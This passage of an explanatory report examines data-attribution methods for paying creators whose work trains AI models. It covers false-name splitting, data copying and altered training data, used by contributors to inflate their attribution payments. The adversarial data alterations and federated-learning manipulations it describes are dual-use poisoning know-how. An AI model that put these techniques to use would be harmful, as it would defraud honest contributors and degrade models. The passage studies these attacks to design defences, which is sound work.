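For the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a freely available music generator, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They then repeated the fine-tuning 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time, and generated 200 clips with the model trained on all 22. They defined an artist's true contribution to a clip as how much the model's loss on that clip rose when they left the artist out of training. The loss rose in 97.6% of the 4,400 combinations of artist and clip. Zhang and colleagues compared these results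 with scores from EK-FAC and from D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for the type of model behind many image and audio generators.

| | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with retraining | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Artists with negative informativeness | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Median size of the change in score per unit of true contribution | 7,966 | 5.25 |

Negative informativeness means that an artist's score tended to be higher on clips to which the artist had contributed less. A royalty would then pay most for the wrong songs, so the formula sets the rate to zero. Under EK-FAC, informativeness was negative for a classical artist with 31 tracks, whose catalogue was the most uniform in genre. Under D-TRAK, that catalogue was the only one of the 22 to qualify for mainly royalty-based pay, and only if the artist's risk aversion was 1 or less.

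Some of the negative results may be due to chance, because 200 clips are too few to measure the relationship reliably for most artists. Each of the 23 models also came from a single training run, so randomness in training may explain part of the mismatch. The median artist's true contribution varied only about a twentieth as much as the error in the score. With a risk aversion of 2, that gives a royalty rate of between 2% and 3%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that today's methods deliver about a tenth of the benefit that perfect attribution would bring over no attribution, and that the ratio of variation in true contribution to error in the score would have to improve 25- to 40-fold to deliver half of that benefit.

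EK-FAC and D-TRAK were equally poor at ranking artists, and their rankings didn't necessarily agree. But a contract that multiplied raw scores by revenue would typically pay about 1,500 times as much under EK-FAC as under D-TRAK.

This is less alarming for a scheme like STIM's, which would divide a fixed sum by percentages, because a factor that applies equally to everyone cancels out. A factor that varies between artists doesn't cancel, though, and comparing rankings may not expose it. If one method scores three catalogues at 50, 30 and 20 and another scores them at 90, 9 and 1, the ranking is the same, but the third catalogue's share falls from 20% to 1%.

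A service could correct the scale of each artist's scores by comparing them with the results of retraining the model without that artist. But it could then measure the artist's contribution to any new song by comparing the original and retrained models' losses on it, and would no longer need the attribution tool. Retraining for each rights holder might be practical for a licence covering 22 record labels, but not for thousands of songwriters. Artists whose music duplicates someone else's would still score close to zero.

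The second experiment used pop songs by 100 artists and the Anticipatory Music Transformer, which generates notes instead of audio. Zhang and colleagues again retrained the model without each artist's songs in turn, and tested TRAK and LoGra, a kind of influence function that takes less compute. LoGra was clearly better, but neither method was precise enough for any artist to prefer royalties to a fixed fee. The typical scales of the two methods differed by a factor of about ten trillion.

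Competition between services may not make attribution precise enough to set royalties. If each creator licenses to only one service, the model predicts that the service with the second-best attribution gains nothing from improving it until it overtakes the leader. Collecting societies could avoid this problem by licensing to several services and paying for better measurement themselves.

### Songs that influence and songs that resemble

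An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), looks more encouraging. They also used the Anticipatory Music Transformer and pop songs from the same source. They removed random groups of training excerpts, retrained the model, and checked whether attribution scores predicted the effect on 500 generated pieces. The rank correlation was 0.37 for TRAK and 0.41 for LoGra. They conclude that attribution is a workable substitute for retraining. But a royalty requires following one artist's contribution from song to song, which is a different task from predicting the effect of removing random groups.

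Deng and colleagues then replaced the attribution scores with measures of how similar each training excerpt was to the generated piece. Two of these, MERT and CLAP, use neural networks to compare audio, and the third, PMI, compares melodies. Their correlations with the retraining results were 0.016, 0.014 and 0.068, so similarity barely predicted influence.

The few excerpts with the highest influence scores, however, sounded much more like the generated music than the rest did. Excerpts at the very bottom of the ranking, which made the generated music less likely, were also somewhat more similar than average. In a listening study with 20 generated pieces, listeners' similarity ratings followed the same pattern. Some excerpts had a strong influence without obviously resembling the generated music. When Deng and colleagues removed these "hidden influencers" and retrained the model, it became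 worse at predicting a generated piece than when they removed random excerpts.

In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated pieces that depend on the same training music sound alike. They fine-tuned four generators on 30,000 ten-second segments, generated 480 pieces with each, and grouped the pieces by which segments had influenced them. Two pieces in the same group shared a genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% for random groups. Comparisons of timbre and harmony gave similarly low figures. Han and colleagues conclude that the groups are unrelated to genre or sound, but "weakly related" would be more accurate, since some of the figures are more than twice chance.

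The groups still reflected something real in the models. In all 12 cases in one model, removing the segments that scored highest for a group damaged that group's pieces more than any other group's. Nobody yet knows what the pieces in a group have in common.

Han and colleagues also found that some segments scored highly for almost everything a model generated, so part of each score did not depend on the particular piece. This part accounted for about 1% to 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the method and the model. If a service paid by these scores, it would keep paying for the same recordings whatever its users generated, in effect giving a fixed fee to an arbitrary group of people. Han and colleagues suggest that this part is closer to a general payment for training.

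A collecting society could detect the problem without retraining a model. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, measure how strongly a method's scores for different outputs correlate with each other. High correlations mean that the scores depend little on the output. On a model for which retraining results were available, this check ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did. STIM could run it on the monthly analyses that its licensees submit.

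Even if everyone accepted the attribution scores, someone would still have to choose a rule for dividing the royalties. Deng and colleagues simulated several. When the royalties for each generated piece went only to its most influential excerpt, a tenth of the excerpts received all the money. When the royalties were split equally among each piece's top 500 excerpts, the highest-earning tenth received about 20%. That share rose to 46% when higher-ranked excerpts among the 500 received more.

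### What a fair payment should follow

Supporters of basing royalties on causal influence would pay people for what the AI company gained from their work. Suppose a model learned some unusual chord changes from an obscure jazz album and now uses them in pop songs that sound nothing like jazz. The company gained from the album, but royalties based on resemblance would pay the musicians nothing. If they and others like them withdrew their music, the model would get worse. Royalties based on resemblance can also reward people who contributed nothing, since thousands of songs share the same few chord progressions.

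The case for basing royalties on resemblance starts with the harm to artists. A generated song that sounds like a particular singer can take listeners and commissions from that singer, but a song that drew on the singer's recordings in ways no one can hear probably won't. Human musicians also learn from records without owing royalties to the artists who influenced them. The musicologist Brian McBrearty, in *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance* (2026), calls paying by influence "nonsensical" from a copyright standpoint, though he allows that this may not matter.

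Resemblance is also easier for outsiders to check. A songwriter can listen to two songs and dispute a match, but can't inspect the gradients used to calculate an attribution score. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that Sony's attribution technology compares AI-generated music with existing music when a developer won't cooperate. The article also calls the gap between the headline about the technology and the underlying research "fairly big".

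*ARIA* found that the results of music similarity searches depend on which aspects of music the software picks up, while courts and musicologists consider melody, harmony and rhythm separately. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned music generators on one to six clips of a chosen melody, instrument, artist or genre, then tested whether similarity tools could find those clips from the generated music. The tools struggled, even though the test used only a handful of known sources.

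Causal influence and resemblance can be grounds for separate payments. Causal influence is the better reason to pay for training, but current tools can't divide that payment finely, so fixed fees or preset shares of revenue make more sense for now. Resemblance is a good reason for an additional payment when a generated song is close enough to an existing one for listeners to confirm the match. Deng and colleagues found that resemblance and influence tended to agree only for close matches, which supports limiting the additional payment to those cases.

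### Recording the sources when the music is made

Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-by-Design*, propose building music generators around reference songs that users choose, so that the service knows whom to pay without estimating influence afterwards. Their design separates the music that trains a model from the catalogue that users draw on when generating songs. Before generation, the system checks that the owners of the chosen songs allow the intended use. A user could take the guitar style from one song and the voice from another, or rework a few bars of a solo.

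Users who can't name a suitable song could describe what they want, and search software would select the references. As with ProRata's answer engine, the search ranking would determine who gets paid. Morreale and colleagues think the contribution of training music can't currently be traced, and they try to keep its role small.

A log of reference songs proves that the system received them, but not that they affected the result. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, tested whether references affect the output of MixAudio, a generator made by their company, Neutune. MixAudio generates individual instrumental parts from audio, not text. A short reference recording should determine the timbre, and an optional backing track should determine the harmony.

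When the researchers swapped the reference recording for another, the new part's similarity in timbre to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89. For comparison, unrelated recordings scored 0.66, and a part scored 0.92 against its own reference. When they swapped the backing track, the harmony followed the new one and the timbre barely changed. A rival system, ACE-Step, followed the reference recording but hardly responded to the backing track. A log from ACE-Step could therefore credit a composer whose harmony had almost no effect on the music.

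The model might also reproduce training music that nobody had selected. Kim and colleagues searched for close matches to 994 generated parts, and three of the researchers listened to the 171 parts that the search tools flagged. They counted 32 as reproductions of training recordings. In 31 of these, the match was a second copy of the reference recording, and the log already named the right owner. The remaining part copied a recording whose owner the log didn't name, and the model copied it again in all eight attempts with the same inputs.

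One unlogged copy is a good result, but the search could have missed others, and it didn't cover bass or drums. MixAudio doesn't generate vocals, and Kim and colleagues expect that adding them would increase copying of compositions. The service and the owners could agree in advance how to divide the money when a user chooses several songs. But the company that owes the royalties would normally keep the log, so owners would need a way to check that it is complete.

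## Splitting and copying data to collect more

STIM's equal shares, influence-based royalties and the Shapley value all take the list of contributors as given. A contributor can change that list by opening more accounts and either filling them with copies of the same data or dividing one dataset among them. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Markets*, point out that data, unlike land, labour or capital, can be copied at almost no cost.

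### Listing the same data twice

Anna and Ben, whose articles state the same fact, each get half the value under the Shapley value. If Anna submits her article again from a second account, three accounts hold identical data. Each joins first in a third of the possible orders, so each earns a third. Anna now collects 2/3 and Ben's payment falls to 1/3, though the model is no better. With nine extra copies, Anna would collect 10/11. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) uses the example of a single copy to argue that the usual fairness conditions are inadequate for goods that people can copy freely. Anna gains nothing from copying under leave-one-out scores, but only because she and Ben already get nothing.

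Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, proved that copying their own data never lowers a contributor's total Shapley payment, provided that a dataset adds less the more data the model already has and a copy adds nothing once the original is included.

In their example, a contributor's data are worth 3 if neither of the two other contributors has joined, 2 on average if one has, and 1 if both have. Only the first of the contributor's accounts to join adds anything. The more accounts the contributor has, the earlier the first one tends to join, when its data are worth more.

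| Accounts held | Chance that the first one joins before both others | After one | After both | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 2.33 |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 83% | 15% | 2% | 2.82 |

Each further copy adds less to the copier's total payment, which never exceeds 3, the value of the copier's data alone. The other two contributors lose what the copier gains, because the sum to be divided stays the same. When Han and colleagues trained neural networks on forest records and two collections of images, the copier's share of the Shapley payments rose in every test.

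The condition that copies add nothing is only approximately true, since repeating an example can increase its influence on the model. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) trained models to recognise handwritten digits and added up to 50 copies of one party's images. Overall accuracy fell only slightly.

### Splitting without copying

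In a false-name split, one contributor poses as several to collect more money. This can work even if no two accounts hold the same data. Suppose a buyer will pay $90,000 for a model that recognises three rare diseases, and nothing for a model that misses any of them. One clinic has scans of two of the diseases and another clinic has scans of the third. The buyer needs both clinics, so each gets $45,000. If the first clinic registers its two sets of scans under separate names, the buyer needs all three accounts and each gets $30,000, so the first clinic collects $60,000 instead of $45,000.

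*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with this structure, in which a split raises one contributor's share from 1/2 to 2/3. The clinic could argue that $60,000 is fairer anyway, since it supplied data on two of the three diseases. The Shapley value can't settle that argument, because it divides money among participants without defining who counts as a participant.

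If $n$ contributors are all indispensable, each gets $1/n$. A contributor who splits into $k$ names holds $k$ of the $n+k-1$ equal shares, so the payment grows by a factor of

$$\frac{k/(n+k-1)}{1/n}=\frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

Using two names multiplies a contributor's payment by 4/3 when there are two contributors and by 1.98 when there are a hundred, so in a large scheme a second name almost doubles the payment.

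Splitting can also lose money. Suppose two contributors start with half each, and one of them either copies a dataset or splits it into two parts that are useless apart. That contributor's total becomes:

| | After copying | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Either contribution is enough | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| The model needs both contributions | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Copying or splitting data can lose a contributor money if they misjudge the situation. When the model needs data from both contributors, one who submits the same data from two accounts makes each of those accounts replaceable, while the other contributor remains indispensable. When either contributor's data is enough, a contributor who splits their data between two accounts adds nothing until both parts have joined, and by then the other contributor has often supplied everything the model needs.

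Splitting real data is often safer than this, because half of a large dataset may teach a model nearly as much as the whole, so the split works like a copy. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call one version of splitting the "shell company attack". They gave two groups 100 examples each for an easy classification task, then divided the second group's examples among two, three or four subgroups. If 25 examples teach the model as much as 100 do, four subgroups will together collect 4/5 of the money.

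### The impossibility theorem

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also guarantee that nobody gains from using false names. An example like the two clinics is enough to prove this. A rule that pays exact Shapley values must pay each clinic 1/2 when both are honest, and each account 1/3 after the first clinic splits into two accounts. The first clinic then receives 2/3 instead of 1/2, so it gains from using a false name.

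The theorem applies only to exact Shapley payments for accounts as reported, so a scheme can avoid it by using a different formula or by finding out who owns the accounts.

Agarwal and colleagues had already proved a related result about copying, which explains the difficulty better. Suppose that in one market Anna submits an article from two accounts and Ben submits the same article from one. In a second market, Anna, Ben and Carla each contribute that article independently. If the accounts are anonymous, the payer sees three identical submissions in both cases. A rule that pays out the whole sum and treats identical submissions equally must give each account a third. That is reasonable in the second market, but it gives Anna two thirds of the money in the first. The payer can't fix this with a better calculation, because the submissions don't contain the information needed to tell the two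 markets apart.

### Paying by the Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, often used to measure voting power, averages a contributor's added value over every possible group of the others, with equal weight for each group:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\bigl(V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\bigr)$$

The symbols mean the same as in the Shapley formula. The calculation is equivalent to tossing a coin for every other account to decide whether it is in the group. If Anna has two accounts with the same article, each can add something only when the other is absent, which happens half the time. Each account therefore earns half the original payment, so the first copy gains her nothing. With three accounts her total falls to 3/4 of the original payment, and with $k$ accounts to $k/2^{k-1}$. The same factor applies when she splits her data among $k$ accounts and every account is indispensable.

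The drawback is that Banzhaf payments don't generally add up to the value of the model. If ten newspapers independently report the same fact, each adds something only when the other nine are absent, which has a probability of 1 in 512. Together they would receive about 2% of what the fact is worth.

A scheme could scale up the payments to use the whole sum, but this can restore the incentive to split. Anna's two accounts and Ben's one have equal Banzhaf values, so after scaling each account gets a third and Anna again collects 2/3. Burnat and Davidson warn that rescaling can turn a loss from splitting into a gain. STIM's plan to share a fixed sum in proportion to scores would require this rescaling. But rescaling doesn't always restore the incentive. In tests by Han and colleagues, the Banzhaf value remained robust to copying even when they measured the copier's payment as a percentage of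 all payments.

### Penalties and entry fees

Agarwal and colleagues propose reducing an account's Shapley payment when its data resembles other submissions. They multiply the payment by $e^{-\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the sum of the account's similarities to every other submission, each scored from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, Anna and Ben each receive 18% of the value instead of 50%. If Anna adds a copy, her two accounts together receive 9%.

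So Anna has no reason to copy, but 63% of the money goes unpaid even when no one cheats. Anna's copy would also cut Ben's payment to less than 5%, so a competitor willing to lose some income could use the penalty to hurt Ben.

A milder penalty would help honest contributors only a little. Agarwal and colleagues show that a penalty of this type deters copying only if $c$ extra copies reduce the multiplier to at most $1/(c+1)$ of its previous level, so one copy must at least halve it. The similarity score doesn't depend on who submitted the match, so identical data from another honest contributor must also at least halve it. Ben's payment would fall from 1/2 to at most 1/4 because Anna independently had the same article.

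Charging a fee for each account deters false names without requiring anyone to compare data. Suppose the first clinic could divide its scans into any number of indispensable parts. A second name would bring in another $15,000, a third $7,500 and a fourth $4,500, so the clinic would stop at three names if each extra one carried a $5,000 fee. The fee would have to exceed $15,000 to prevent splitting altogether, and it would then exclude honest contributors who expected to earn less than the fee.

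In a scheme by Ohrimenko and colleagues, every participant supplies data and also buys the resulting model, as hospitals might if they trained a diagnostic model together. Each pays for the improvement over a model trained on its own data alone, and the scheme divides this money among the participants using a modified Shapley value. A hospital that enters twice has to pay twice for the same improvement. In a test with handwritten digits, one party posed as up to five. Its combined score stayed equal to the honest party's, whereas under the ordinary Shapley value it grew with every copy.

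The proof by Ohrimenko and colleagues assumes that each dataset is worth more when the others are present, which is the opposite of the diminishing returns in the theorem by Han and colleagues. Ohrimenko and colleagues say that their scheme may also work without this assumption. However, it needs contributors who want the model, and few songwriters want to buy a music generator.

### Scoring clusters instead of accounts

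Burnat and Davidson's own remedy is to calculate values for clusters of matching data. Software links submissions that match, based on exact matches, records of where the data came from, or similarity between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent content). Submissions connected by a chain of links form one cluster. The software then merges duplicates within each cluster, calculates the cluster's Shapley value, and divides the payment among its accounts. If Anna submits an article under two names and nobody else has it, the two accounts form one cluster and together earn what one account would have earned.

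They tested this in DataMarket-Gym, a benchmark that simulates contributors who try to manipulate their payments. The main test had eight contributors with 60 artificial examples each, and payments depended on the accuracy of a simple classifier. The table gives the attacker's total payment as a multiple of the honest payment, averaged over 50 runs.

| Payment rule | Clean split into three accounts | Copies under extra names |
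|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Equal pay per example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley value of accounts | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Banzhaf value of accounts, not rescaled | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value of clusters, by similarity | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value of clusters, true owners known | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Clustering by similarity reduced copying's gain from 1.74 to 0.96, close to the honest level of 1. It worked equally well when the copies had small random changes. Equal pay per example is the nearest equivalent to STIM's equal shares per work. Splitting a catalogue among several names gains nothing under this rule, but duplicate works earn slightly more than they would under the Shapley value.

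Clustering by similarity had no effect on the gain from the clean split, because the three accounts held different examples, as three strangers' accounts would. The gain disappeared only when Burnat and Davidson gave the system each account's true owner. In practice, that information has to come from outside the data, such as from identity checks, bank details or licences. They cite a 2002 argument by J. R. Douceur that distributed systems can't prevent false identities without a trusted authority or a scarce resource, such as money for a fee.

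A collecting society is better placed than an anonymous market to deal with splitting and copying, because it needs to know whom it is paying. But checking names wouldn't expose shell companies with a common owner. A record group might also register several labels separately for ordinary business reasons, which could affect payments in the same way as deliberate cheating.

When payment is calculated per example, no one needs to know who owns each account. Lee and colleagues propose calculating a Shapley value for every example and paying each account the sum of its examples' values. A fixed set of examples then earns the same total however its owner splits it among accounts. Copying would still increase the number of examples, so Burnat and Davidson suggest merging duplicates before adding up the values.

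This combination would deal with both copying and clean splits, as long as the software finds the copies. But it needs a value for every distinct example, so the calculation could have millions of participants instead of eight. It also changes what honest contributors earn. If the first clinic has 300 scans, the second has 100, and the buyer needs all of them, the first now gets 3/4 of the money instead of half.

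### Honest contributors whose work looks alike

Clustering treats two strangers with the same data like one person with two accounts. In the example from Han and colleagues, two accounts with the same dataset earned 2.33 in total, while a single account earned 2. If the two accounts belong to different people who collected the data independently, clustering reduces each person's payment from 1.17 to 1, a loss of 14%. The similarity penalty would reduce their payments much more, by at least half.

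Dividing the payment within the cluster is harder. If Anna and Ben do have the same article, both belong in the cluster, and equal shares per account would let Anna raise her share from 1/2 to 2/3 by adding a second account. In general, someone who shares a cluster with $g$ other accounts can use $h$ names to raise a share of $1/(g+1)$ to $h/(g+h)$. Equal shares per person would prevent this but require identity checks. Crediting each duplicate to whoever submitted it first would avoid the checks but could reward someone who copied a published article and registered it before its author did.

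Software can also link works that aren't copies. To measure the effect of linking errors, Burnat and Davidson added them to perfect clusters and gave each account in a cluster an equal share of the payment. When the system missed 40% of the true links, the gain from near copies rose only from 0.96 to 1.13. When it wrongly linked 20% of the pairs that belonged to different people, the gain rose to 1.89, which is worse than the 1.71 with no clustering. At 40%, it reached 2.46. A copier with several accounts collects several shares of each cluster, so when a cluster wrongly includes strangers' work, the copier gains at their expense. Splitting the payment according to each account's number of distinct examples reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

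The number of wrong links depends on how similar two works must be before the software links them. For film reviews, a similarity threshold between 0.78 and 0.90 brought the copier's gain down to 1.01. At 0.95 the software missed the altered copies and the gain was 1.92, about the same as with no defence. At 0.50 the gain was 2.02, because the software merged different people's reviews.

Chains of similar works make such merges more likely. If one review resembles a second and the second resembles a third, all three authors end up in one cluster even if the first and third reviews have little in common. Pop songs could be especially vulnerable because many share the same chord progressions, and a loose threshold might merge much of a genre.

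The right threshold also varies with the material and the embeddings. Burnat and Davidson recommend checking in advance whether any threshold separates altered copies from honest contributors' work, and not clustering by similarity if none does. Even with a good threshold, contributors would need a way to challenge a merge, for example by using drafts or recording sessions to prove they worked independently.

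## Altering data to raise its influence score

Identity checks and duplicate detection don't catch a contributor who uses one name, copies nothing and alters the data itself. In tests, Wang and colleagues made barely visible changes to images and some cruder changes to text, which raised a contributor's pay to between 185% and 644% of the honest level.

### Paying the top scorers

The experiments use an imaginary market in which an AI developer regularly retrains its model on mostly the same data plus some new deliveries, much as the maker of a music generator might add recent releases. In the first round, all contributors are honest. Before the second, one contributor studies the first model and alters the data they are about to deliver.

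After retraining, the developer runs the model on a set of test examples and estimates how much each training example influenced each result. For every test example, the $k$ highest-scoring training examples each earn the same fixed sum and the rest earn nothing. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because small influence scores are the least reliable. A contributor who supplies the set of examples $A$ receives the share

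$$c(A)=\frac{1}{k\,|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\bigl|A\cap \mathrm{Top}_k(v)\bigr|$$

where $V$ is the set of test examples and $\mathrm{Top}_k(v)$ contains the $k$ training examples with the highest scores for test example $v$. The sum counts the paid places that the contributor's data occupy. In the experiments $k$ was 100, so 1,000 test images would create 100,000 equal payments, and a contributor whose images took 980 of the places would collect 0.98% of the money.

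The rule ignores negative scores, so a contributor who cheats can profit from data that strongly influence the model without improving it overall. Under the influence formula, an example with a larger gradient gets larger positive and negative scores, so it may help the model with some test images and hurt it with others. It reaches the top 100 for the images it helps with, and its owner pays nothing for the harm.

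The cheating contributor doesn't know the test examples or anyone's scores. The contributor either knows what kind of data the developer uses and how it trains the model, or can submit inputs to the finished model and see its predictions, as any customer of a commercial AI service can.

### Rehearsing, and looking unusual

A contributor who knows the data and the training method can train substitute models on similar data plus their own, then calculate influence scores on those models. They can then adjust their images slightly in whichever direction raises the scores. Wang and colleagues used 50 substitutes and a crude attribution method that compares two gradients and leaves out the Hessian. The changes still raised scores when the developer used a better method.

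Unusual data points tend to score high, and a contributor who can only query the model can exploit this. For example, they can alter a photograph of a cat until the model is less sure that it shows a cat, although a person still sees one and the label is still correct. Wang and colleagues did not change labels because a cat labelled "dog" would usually make the model worse, get negative scores and be easier to spot.

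Either plan could fail, because the developer calculates the scores on the next model, after training it on the altered images. Wang and colleagues prove that for models with a simple bowl-shaped loss, retraining with one of $n$ examples changed shifts the scores by an amount of order $1/n$. An image that would score high on the old model will therefore score high on the new one if most of the data stay the same. Neural networks don't meet the conditions of the proof, but the method worked on them too.

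The table gives the contributor's pay after altering the data, as a percentage of their pay for the same data unaltered.

| Data and model | Attribution method | Rehearsing on substitutes | Making data look unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | Influence function | 456% | 644% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | TRAK | 417% | 596% |
| Smaller set of digits, simple neural network | Shapley value | 286% | 195% |
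| Colour photographs, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 217% | 185% |
| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | Not tested | 263% |

In the logistic regression test, the contributor supplied 100 of the 11,000 images. Making them look unusual raised the contributor's share of the pay from 0.98% to 6.31%. Random changes of the same size hardly affected pay for the digits, but raised the share for the colour photographs from 0.95% to 1.25%. Making the photographs look unusual raised it to 1.76%, so more than a third of that gain may have come simply from changing the images.

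The result for text is less worrying than the results for images, because an editor would probably notice the misspellings. Wang and colleagues replaced 15 characters in each passage, for a model that reads 64 characters at a time.

### Simple fixes that didn't work

Paying only for influence on correct predictions doesn't limit payment to useful data, because an example can strongly influence a correct prediction that the model would have made without it. When Wang and colleagues tried this rule in three of the image tests, altered data still earned between 206% and 836% of the pay for unaltered data. In five of the six comparisons, the gain was larger than without the rule.

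The developer could also train on cropped, shifted or rotated versions of each image, which might weaken a carefully designed change. This cut the gains by more than half for logistic regression but increased them for both neural networks. With ResNet-18, rehearsing earned 821% of honest pay, compared with 217% without the modified images.

Keeping the attribution method and the model's internals secret offers little protection either. On the smaller set of digits, Wang and colleagues altered the images without knowing the developer's attribution method, then scored them with three different methods. Pay roughly doubled or more each time. A contributor with full access to the model's parameters reached 662% for logistic regression and 234% for ResNet-18, only slightly more than contributors without access. Secrecy about the model would also make it harder for honest contributors to check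 their scores.

### Joint training

Hospitals that can't share patient records can still train a model together. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the parameters. A coordinator averages the changes, sends out the updated model, and repeats the process. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies whether one participant can gain more credit than its data deserve.

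The experiments had ten participants, each with about 3,000 images from only some of the categories. The coordinator credited each participant with a Shapley value based on how much its changes improved the shared model. The participant with the lowest credit then cheated by adding a small number of images from a ready-made image generator. It chose categories missing from its own data and adjusted the images so that its changes pointed in the direction the shared model was already moving.

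On colour photographs with ResNet-18, the cheat's share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, and its rank rose from last to second. In each of nine combinations of data and model, the cheat started last and finished between second and seventh. It also gained when the coordinator used leave-one-out scores instead.

With the cheating, the model's accuracy rose in three of the nine combinations, by up to 7.1 percentage points, and fell in six, by 0.9 to 4.4 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as preserving accuracy, but a fall of 4.4 points could matter in a medical model. Still, the drops were generally smaller than those from crude sabotage such as mislabelling images, so a coordinator watching only accuracy might not suspect anything.

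The extra credit is much easier to defend where accuracy rose than where it fell, because the participant arguably filled a gap in the training data. Even then, the coordinator could have run the same image generator itself, and there is no reason to pay a hospital for artificial records under a scheme meant to reward hospitals for real patient records.

In another test, a participant used no artificial images and only pointed its changes in the direction of the shared model's recent progress. It rose from tenth place to seventh, partly by getting credit for progress that the whole group had made.

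Most honest participants lost credit, although a few kept their share or gained slightly. Gao and colleagues convert scores into shares by first subtracting the lowest score from everyone's, which normally leaves the participant in last place with nothing. When the cheat moves out of last place, an honest participant takes its place. That participant could lose its whole payment without having changed anything, and would have no obvious way to find out why.

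The two approaches from Wang and colleagues worked less well in joint training. The cheating participant started in tenth place and rose to sixth by rehearsing on substitutes and to eighth by making its data look unusual, compared with fourth using the artificial images. The coordinator scored each participant's combined changes by their effect on accuracy, so individual images with a strong influence counted for less. Changing what a scheme measures can therefore weaken one form of cheating, but contributors may find another that works on the new measure.

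### What a real market would change

These experiments used small models. In Wang and colleagues' largest test, which had 60,000 images, rehearsing raised the contributor's share about twentyfold, from 0.09% to 1.81%. The effect doesn't seem to vanish as datasets grow, but 60,000 images is tiny compared with the data behind a commercial image generator. Neither team altered music, and no real contributor has been shown to have earned money this way. Burnat and Davidson's DataMarket-Gym also covers poisoned data and contributors who choose strategically what to submit, but only in simulation.

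Each experiment also had only one contributor who altered their data. If every contributor did so equally well, nobody would gain much, but the developer would be training on distorted images.

The experiments had no penalty for being caught. If contributors who were caught forfeited that round's pay, the developer would have to catch between 46% and 84% of cheats to make cheating unprofitable on average, given the gains that Wang and colleagues found. If the developer also expelled those it caught, and each lost ten future rounds of honest pay, catching between 7% and 33% would be enough. A record label with a valuable catalogue has much more to lose from expulsion than someone who can open a new account the next day.

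Both punishments require evidence that someone altered the data on purpose. A photograph can be unusual because of a dirty lens, and a recording because the musician wanted it to sound strange. For an existing catalogue, the developer could avoid having to establish intent by obtaining copies made before the first model was available to study, since nobody could have tailored them to the model's weaknesses. This would avoid penalising original work but leave new releases unprotected.

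### Filters that remove unusual data

Most standard defences against bad data look for examples or participants that differ from the rest, so they are poorly suited to these attacks. In a test by Gao and colleagues, one of ten participants was a cheat that designed its changes to resemble everyone else's. A common filter that discards changes far from the majority's correctly identified the cheat in at most 2% of rounds, compared with 10% for picking a participant at random.

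Filters might do better against data altered to look unusual, but they would also catch data that really are unusual. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, studied a score called self-influence:

$$SI(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}Q^{-1}\phi(z)$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is a list of numbers describing how the model's output for example $z$ changes with the model's parameters, and $Q$ measures how much those numbers vary across the training data. The score is high when $\phi(z)$ points in a direction that few other training examples share.

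With a single number per example, self-influence is the square of that number divided by the average square. Suppose nine songs differ from a typical tempo by 10 beats per minute and a tenth song differs by 60. The average square is 450, so the nine songs score 0.22 each and the tenth scores 8. It would score 8 whether someone mistyped its tempo or the band played very fast.

Li and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 5,000 of 50,000 photographs and ranked them all by self-influence. The top 10,000 included 94.1% of the mislabelled photographs, which is useful if a person then checks all 10,000, but about 5,300 of them had correct labels. A developer who automatically refused to pay for the top fifth would deny payment for more correctly labelled photographs than mislabelled ones. Li and colleagues also didn't test the score against contributors trying to raise their pay, who have good reason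 to keep their labels correct.

Another proposed use of self-influence doesn't remove any data. The method calculates a range within which each attribution score should stay if the training data shift by a limited amount. If the ranges for two examples don't overlap, the order of their scores is stable. In a test that trained only the last layer of the network, the ranges didn't overlap for 68.7% of the pairs compared. With an ordinary measure of distance, the ranges were so wide that they overlapped for every pair.

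A payment scheme could use the ranking only where it is stable and divide the money equally elsewhere. However, the ranges are wider for examples with high self-influence, so rare work would more often receive an equal share. This is milder than exclusion, but the owner of a rare recording that deserved more would still lose money.

### Adding reputation

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, measured how a filter called Krum affects honest contributors. Krum ranks examples by how closely their gradients resemble those of their nearest neighbours, and Zahn and colleagues kept the top 70%. In a simulated group of contributors, the filter kept 88% of the experts' data, 75% of the honest novices' data and 31% of the data from attackers, who had submitted wrong labels.

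On a forest-cover dataset with 30% of the labels wrong, filtering raised the error rate to 34.1%, from 29.3% for a model trained on all the data. Zahn and colleagues think the filter discarded difficult but correctly labeled examples, which a model needs in order to learn where one category ends and another begins.

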